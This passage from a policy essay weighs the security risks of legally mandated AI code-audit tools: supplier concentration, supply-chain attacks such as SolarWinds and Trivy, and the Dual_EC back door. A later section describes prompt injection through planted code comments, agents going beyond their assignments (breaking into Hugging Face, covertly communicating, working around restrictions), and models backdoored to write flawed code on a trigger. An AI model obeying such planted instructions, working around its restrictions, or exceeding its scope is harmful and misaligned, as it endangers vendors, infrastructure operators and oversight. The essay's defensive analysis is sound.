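A few American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supply most of the strongest AI models, and Chinese companies supply most of the rest. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A buyer may find dozens of security products on the market, but many of them rely on the same few models.

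Customers can lose access to a model quickly, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign person use its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreign citizens working in the United States, and Anthropic could not quickly tell its users' nationalities, so it switched the models off for everyone. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers of the older Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their access, but the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, lost it.

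The department relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It lifted the controls on 1 July without ever having explained them, Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. The shutdown had lasted 19 days for some customers, longer than the 14 days an audit law might give a vendor to confirm a reported flaw.

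Access is limited even in normal times. When Anthropic released its 5.2 models in November 2026, it made Fable generally available with strong cybersecurity safeguards and let organisations in security and biomedical research apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model. For a small vendor using Fable, those safeguards may block some of the work an auditor needs to do.

Other countries are more exposed than the United States. If a European law had required audits with Mythos, a decision in Washington could have put a German vendor in breach of it in June. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries GPS in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite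 the alliance. Few countries could do the same with AI, because the cost of training the best models rises two- to threefold or more each year.

A cheaper protection is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Nobody can switch off a copy that a vendor already has, although China could stop its companies from releasing new models. This protection works better for users who have source code. In Yang's test, which supplied source code, Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 found 74.7% of the flaws, statistically level with the best closed models. In the Windows test, which supplied no source code, the same model found 13 flaws and GPT-6 Sol found 116. Vendors have their own source code, so they could lose access to the American models without falling very far behind, but an outside tester with only the compiled program would lose much more.

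### The argument over Windows

Security specialists had a similar argument in 2003, when most computers ran Microsoft Windows and worms were spreading between them within minutes. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven specialists, argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. An attack that worked on one Windows computer worked on nearly all of them, so a single flaw could disrupt whole industries at once. The report compared this to farmers all planting the same crop, and called for governments to limit any one operating system to half of the computers in a critical industry. It was published by an association whose members included Microsoft's competitors. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, lead author Dan Geer lost his job at the security company @stake, which said he had not obtained its approval.

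Critics replied that uniform systems are easier to maintain. A company with one operating system needs only one set of experts and one patching routine. A second system costs money and can make a break-in more likely. Suppose that on any given day each system has a 10% chance of containing an unpatched flaw that attackers can use. A company with one system is exposed on 10% of days. If it runs two with independent flaws, at least one is exposed on 19% of days, though both are exposed on only 1%. Diversity makes a total shutdown much less likely but gives more chances to an intruder who needs only one way in. A government worried about the whole economy may prefer diversity, but an individual company often will not.

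Microsoft later adopted a compromise in Windows Vista, which arranged parts of its memory differently on each computer so that an attack that worked on one machine would often fail on the next. Geer felt "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). In 2009 the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argued that a monoculture with this automatic variety was a sensible defence, because it kept the advantages of uniform management.

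Hedden and Raghavan (2026) concluded in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that having everyone use the same algorithm for decisions such as hiring and lending is less of a problem than critics supposed. Their conclusion applies only partly to security, because attackers search security tools for mistakes they can exploit, for example to shut down a hospital.

The critics' best argument in 2003 was that running a second operating system gives attackers more software to attack. That argument is also weaker for code audits, because scanning the same code with a second tool mostly adds cost, apart from the risk that someone attacks the vendor through the tool.

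### Which remedies are worth paying for

A law that requires a result instead of a specific product lets vendors change tools, but it won't produce variety by itself, as the widespread reliance on CrowdStrike suggests. Inspectors would see the model version in each vendor's scan logs, so a regulator could publish how many vendors relied on each model. If more than half relied on the same one, the regulator could test vendors with planted flaws that the model was known to miss.

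Vendors could also rotate their tools from year to year. This makes sense among models of similar strength, but a weak model that replaced a strong one would miss more flaws than it newly caught. Adding a second scan is safer. In the cost example, another $40,000 for scanning would raise the $840,000 total by about 5%, not counting the cost of triaging and repairing whatever it found. The second scan should use a model from a different company, and the vendor should check that the two products don't run on the same model.

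Money for a second tool is probably better spent on a fuzzer than on another AI tool. Fuzzing doesn't depend on judging whether code looks wrong, so it misses flaws for different reasons. Suppose the AI tool misses 30% of flaws and the fuzzer misses 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss 21%. Adding a second AI tool that also misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two tools' misses, would leave 21.6% undetected. Real fuzzers won't be fully independent of AI tools, since code that is hard to reach is hard for both.

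Fuzzing helps less with logic errors, which made up 13 of the 23 flaws that every model missed in Yang's test. Ghanem adds that formal proofs, which show mathematically that a program meets a written rule, can make checks independent again for the faults they cover, but someone still has to choose the rule. For login checks and payment approvals, a human expert who hasn't seen the AI's report is likely to add more than a third model.

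Staged updates are the cheapest protection against a repeat of the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected machines first and watched for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Customers could already choose to run an older version of Falcon, CrowdStrike's security software, but that setting did not cover files like this one. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing them in stages too. An operator with a three-day deadline for an urgent patch can still update a few machines in the first hours and the rest the next day. A waterworks with a single controller cannot stage updates, so its vendor would have to test the patch on spare equipment first.

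If an AI tool is withdrawn, an audit law could pause deadlines for vendors that lose access through no fault of their own. The pause should be short, perhaps 30 days, because attackers may still have their own tools. Vendors would therefore need to keep a substitute ready, such as an open-weight model on their own servers. They could test it once a year on code they had already audited to see how much it missed.

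## Could the required tools become a way in for attackers?

An attacker taking control of a required tool is a worse problem than the tool becoming unavailable, because an audit law can pause its deadlines during an outage. An attacker who controls an AI auditor can see a vendor's source code and a list of its weaknesses. Many vendors run such tools on the machines that build their products, which also hold the keys for publishing new releases. If the tool can edit code, the attacker can put a flaw into the next release, and customers will install it because it comes from their usual supplier. Staff expect a scanner to open thousands of files, so its behaviour raises few alarms. A mandate would put the same tools into many vendors at once and show attackers which ones to study.

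### Attacks that arrived as updates

GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service attacked SolarWinds customers in 2020 through Orion, the company's network monitoring software. The intruders first tested whether they could add code to Orion. From February 2020 they hid a back door, a secret means of remote access, in a file sent out with Orion updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign only after finding intruders in its own network that November.

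SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had broken into fewer than 100 customers, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. That is less than one customer in 180. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran Orion on isolated networks, where the back door could not contact its controllers. But the attackers chose their victims. They got into nine US federal agencies, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). A power company or a large hospital would also be more likely than the average customer to attract a foreign intelligence service.

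Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security, is closer to an AI auditing tool. It checks software for known flaws, and many companies run it automatically each time they build a product. According to the security company GitGuardian, a bot exploited a badly configured part of Trivy's build process in late February 2026 and stole an access token, a kind of password for programs. Aqua replaced its credentials but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers used those to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

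The attackers also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on an add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub, where many companies store and build their code, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). A build script that had safely used one of those versions for a year now downloaded the attackers' code. That code copied passwords and keys, then ran the real scan, so staff saw the usual results.

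The Trivy team discovered the attack in about three hours, although some labels stayed dangerous for about twelve. One victim was the European Commission, which had received the bad version through its normal updates. The attackers stole a key to one of its cloud accounts that day, and its security staff got their first alerts five days later. The attackers took 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data relating to up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. Microsoft (2026) linked the same campaign to attacks on other developer tools, including the code scanner KICS and LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models.

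Aqua's paid product seems to have escaped because it adopts changes from the free version late, after a security review. Waiting a day before installing new versions would also have protected people who downloaded the malicious program. It would not have protected those whose build scripts used the redirected labels, because the code behind a version they already relied on had changed. It would not have helped SolarWinds' customers either, because the back door went unnoticed for months. Delay is also dangerous when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, which is why CISA gives agencies only three days in the worst cases. An audit law could allow a week's wait before installing new versions of the scanning tool, but not before patching the systems it scans.

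### A weakness with federal approval

SolarWinds and Aqua didn't know that attackers had corrupted their products. The weakness in the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG was part of its design, and the government's approval process helped spread it.

Encryption needs random numbers that nobody can guess. Dual_EC_DRBG produces them using two fixed, public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplies a secret number s by Q to make its output, and by P to make the next secret. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

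d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

so multiplying the output by d gives the next secret, and with it every later "random" number, including those that become encryption keys. (The program trims each output slightly, but an attacker can guess the missing part.) Working out d from P and Q alone is practically impossible.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the method of that name became a standard. The NSA supplied the design and the points, and NIST made it an official option in June 2006. In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that the points could hide a back door. NIST kept the method, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. In September 2013, newspapers reported on leaked documents that appeared to confirm that the NSA had planted the weakness. By then, dozens of federally validated commercial software libraries offered the method.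 RSA Security had made it the default in a widely used library, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so.

Vendors could have removed the danger by generating their own points, but the standard required any product seeking federal certification to use the official ones (Project Bullrun, *The basic back door*, 2014). NIST removed the method from its draft guidance in April 2014, more than six years after the public warning (NIST, 2014). Most of the validated products also included other generators, so it is unclear how many customers depended on the weak one.

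The back door could also be reused. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen devices, which connect offices over encrypted links. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016), somebody had changed one of the Dual EC points, which made it possible to decrypt the traffic.

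A review that NIST commissioned said the agency lacked independence from the NSA, according to Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency’s cryptography ‘back door’, say scientists*. This matters for AI tools because the head of the NSA now decides which models count as advanced in cyber operations. If an audit law approved tools on that basis, buyers, especially foreign ones, might suspect that the NSA, which exploits flaws, had helped choose them. A vendor with reasonable grounds for suspicion should be able to drop an approved tool immediately without breaking the law.

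### Suppliers that governments came to distrust

The year 2000 repair raised similar worries about people. Companies had given outside programmers, many of them abroad, access to the code of their most important systems. In 1999 the FBI's infrastructure protection centre warned that some of these contractors might plant back doors while correcting dates, and that autumn its director said there were indications of this happening. In December GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration had let foreign nationals work on the code of critical systems without all the background checks its own rules required.

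No confirmed case of sabotage by a repair contractor seems to have become public since. That is mildly reassuring, but the standard tests, which set a computer's clock past midnight to check for date errors, would not have found a back door such as a secret password.

In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security, which no longer trusted the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, ordered civilian agencies to stop using its products. Kaspersky acknowledged that year that its software had copied NSA hacking tools from a home computer in 2014 during a normal search for malicious files. It said it had deleted the files and shared them with nobody.

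Seven years later, in June 2024, the Commerce Department banned new sales to everyone else in the United States from 20 July and updates from 29 September. It argued that Moscow could force the company to hand over data or misuse its access. The company denied being a threat, and the department relied largely on what Russia could do rather than on a published example of sabotage through an update. Existing customers could legally keep using the product, but antivirus software soon loses its value without updates.

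That September some American users found that Kaspersky's software had removed itself and installed UltraAV, another company's product. Kaspersky had arranged the transfer and emailed customers about it, but many were surprised. A hostile supplier could use the same access to install malicious software.

Customers had about 100 days to replace Kaspersky, and there were plenty of alternatives. No general law required them to own that product. If an audit law named specific tools, a ban on one of them could leave vendors unable to obey both the law and the ban. Otherwise, an audit tool should be easier to replace than antivirus software, as long as the vendor keeps its findings in a format another tool can read.

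### What an AI model adds

Unlike an ordinary scanner, an AI model may follow instructions written in the code it reads, so an attacker can plant them there. For example, a comment in an open-source package could say that experts have already checked the file and the model should skip it. Developers have made models better at ignoring such instructions, but nobody can guarantee that a model always will. A model that follows them may miss a flaw or, if it has passwords and internet access, leak the passwords.

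AI-written patches can introduce flaws. One patch in the November batch of 45 curl reports would have done so, but curl's maintainers caught the flaw because they read the patch. If one patch in 45 were that bad, the vendor in the cost example would add four or five flaws across its 200 fixes a year, though a single case can't establish a rate.

Using an outside AI service also means sending it source code, which may be a vendor's most valuable secret. Attackers could then steal the code from the AI company, or a court or government could demand it. Encryption in transit doesn't remove this risk, because the model normally has to process the code in readable form. A vendor can negotiate limits on storage and on use for training, but will have difficulty checking that the AI company follows them.

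Finally, an agent may go beyond its assignment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating with each other. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

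These incidents happened in tests and internal use, so we can't tell from them how often a customer's audit would go wrong. But an auditing agent does similar work, often exploiting a flaw to confirm it. That is harmless on a vendor's test machine but could stop a pump at a working water plant.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 specialists ranked limits on what AI agents may do third among priorities in AI security. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that would profit from such controls, and RAND, the research organisation that reviewed the paper, asked its reviewers to take this into account.

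### A list of everyone's unfixed flaws

A mandate would also produce many descriptions of unfixed flaws, which Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, is meant to collect. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, called such a collection "a juicy target" and told Cybersecurity Dive that one break-in could give an attacker the flaws in more than a thousand software projects, which would be easier than hacking each project separately.

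The government has published little about how it protects the collection. The White House launch statement did not mention the subject. The administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A senior official told reporters, including one from The Record, that administrators were still building a way to share flaws with the people who needed them without leaks, although the clearinghouse was already accepting reports. Some secrecy about defences is sensible, but the government could say who may read reports of unfixed flaws, how long it keeps them, and whether anyone outside has tested the system.

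VINCE, the platform that receives the reports, has had security flaws. The vulnerability database vuln.today lists one from 2026 that let outsiders create or change reports automatically by forging an email's sender address, and one from 2024 that exposed users' information to other account holders. Both were rated medium severity, and neither entry records any theft of details about unfixed flaws. CISA is also losing experience in this area. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its tracking of software flaws, planned to leave for a new job in November, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*.

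Attackers have reached such collections before. In January 2024 intruders used flaws in an Ivanti product to get into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments. CISA found no evidence that they had taken data. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that someone had used a privileged account to read about 185 restricted Firefox bug reports, 53 of which described severe security flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 when the intruder saw them, but it believed the intruder had used one of the other ten to attack Firefox users.

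Fixing flaws quickly protected Mozilla better than secrecy did. The number of unfixed flaws in a collection is roughly the number added each month multiplied by the months each takes to fix. If 1,000 are added a month and each takes three months to patch, a thief could steal details of about 3,000 unfixed flaws at any time. Cutting the repair time to one month reduces that to about 1,000.

Gold Eagle could also hold less information, with vendors keeping the technical details and giving the clearinghouse only the product's name, the severity and a contact. But then the clearinghouse couldn't confirm a flaw or recognise when two reports describe the same one, which are among its main purposes. As a compromise, Gold Eagle could delete the instructions for triggering a flaw once CERT/CC's analysts had confirmed it. Closing Gold Eagle would not remove the risk, because AI companies and vendors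 hold their own lists of flaws. Anthropic's list alone includes thousands of findings that maintainers have not yet patched.

### What the safeguards cost

No single safeguard covers all these risks.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the vendor's own machines | Theft of source code from the AI company | Costly hardware and a smaller choice of models |
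| Give the agent read-only access and a disposable copy for tests, without passwords or internet | Stolen keys, tampering, and agents reaching live systems | Staff must prepare a working copy |
| Have a person approve every patch | New flaws in AI-written code | Engineers' time |
| Delete details of findings after a set time | What a thief can learn | Inspectors lose evidence |
| Check suppliers before buying | Careless or hostile companies | Misses break-ins the supplier hasn't noticed |

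Read-only access is probably the most worthwhile safeguard. It would have greatly reduced the damage from the Trivy attack, because the malicious code took whatever keys it could reach and needed a connection to send them out. A model on an outside service needs a connection to its supplier, but the vendor can block all others. Microsoft and CERT-EU both recommend giving automated build tools as few permissions as possible and locking each add-on to an exact version by its digital fingerprint. An attacker can't redirect a fingerprint to different code, as the Trivy attackers did with version labels.

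Running the model in-house costs more. A server that can run the largest open-weight models may cost several hundred thousand dollars, compared with $40,000 for a year's scanning in the cost example. A small vendor could rent one, but its code would then be on a cloud company's servers instead of an AI company's. Running a model locally also doesn't make it trustworthy. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can be trained to write safe code normally and flawed code when a particular trigger appears, and that standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Inspecting a model's weights won't reliably reveal such a trigger.

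Having an engineer approve each of the 200 fixes is fairly cheap. At two hours per fix and $100 an hour, the vendor pays $40,000, about 5% of the example's total. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder. An engineer who has approved 150 good patches in a row may barely read the next one, so the vendor could occasionally slip in a patch with a known fault to see whether the reviewer catches it.

Limits on storage conflict with the inspector's need to recheck rejected findings. A vendor could keep the details of those findings on its own encrypted system until the next inspection and then delete them, but it should keep the records of who opened them for much longer. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect after the SolarWinds attack.

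Supplier checks mainly catch companies with obvious weaknesses. A questionnaire would not have revealed the back door in Orion, because SolarWinds did not know about it. Even basic checks have been hard to establish. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) reports that in 2020 none of 23 federal agencies had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing supply-chain risks. A town with two control engineers will not do better alone, so a regulator could check the few AI suppliers once for everyone. It should publish the reasons for its decisions, given what happened with Dual_EC_DRBG.

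### Compared with leaving the flaws alone

Attackers can use the same models to search for flaws in a system even if its operator refuses an audit. The useful comparison is therefore between the attacks an audit prevents and those its tool makes possible.

The earlier estimate for Fairmead, the fictional water utility, was a 0.18% yearly chance of an attack that an audit might have stopped. Suppose the tool ran on Fairmead's live control network, attackers took over the tool's supplier in 1% of years, and they used that access against Fairmead one time in five. The tool would then add a 0.2% yearly chance of an attack, slightly more than the most it could prevent. If the tool instead ran on an isolated copy at the supplier, attackers who took over the supplier might steal the code and the findings, but they would still have to break into the plant. If they managed that one time in 50, the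 added risk would be 0.02%, a ninth of the most the tool could prevent.

These numbers are guesses, except for the 0.18%, which rests partly on invented figures. The benefit should rise as AI makes flaws easier to exploit. If attacks through undiscovered flaws became five times as common, an audit could prevent up to 0.9% a year, and even the badly placed tool might be worth having. The isolated copy would still be safer, so an audit law should not require operators to install AI tools on live control systems.

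The balance also depends on whether the code is public. Anyone can already scan an open-source component, so a vendor reveals nothing by sending it to the strongest outside service, and only the findings need protection. Private code, such as a pump controller's, needs protection too. In the tests described earlier, an open-weight model did about as well as the best closed ones when it had source code, but found far fewer flaws without it. A thief with the controller's source code could therefore find far more flaws with a free model than an attacker without it. The same result suggests that the vendor would lose little by scanning that code with an open-weight model on its own machines.
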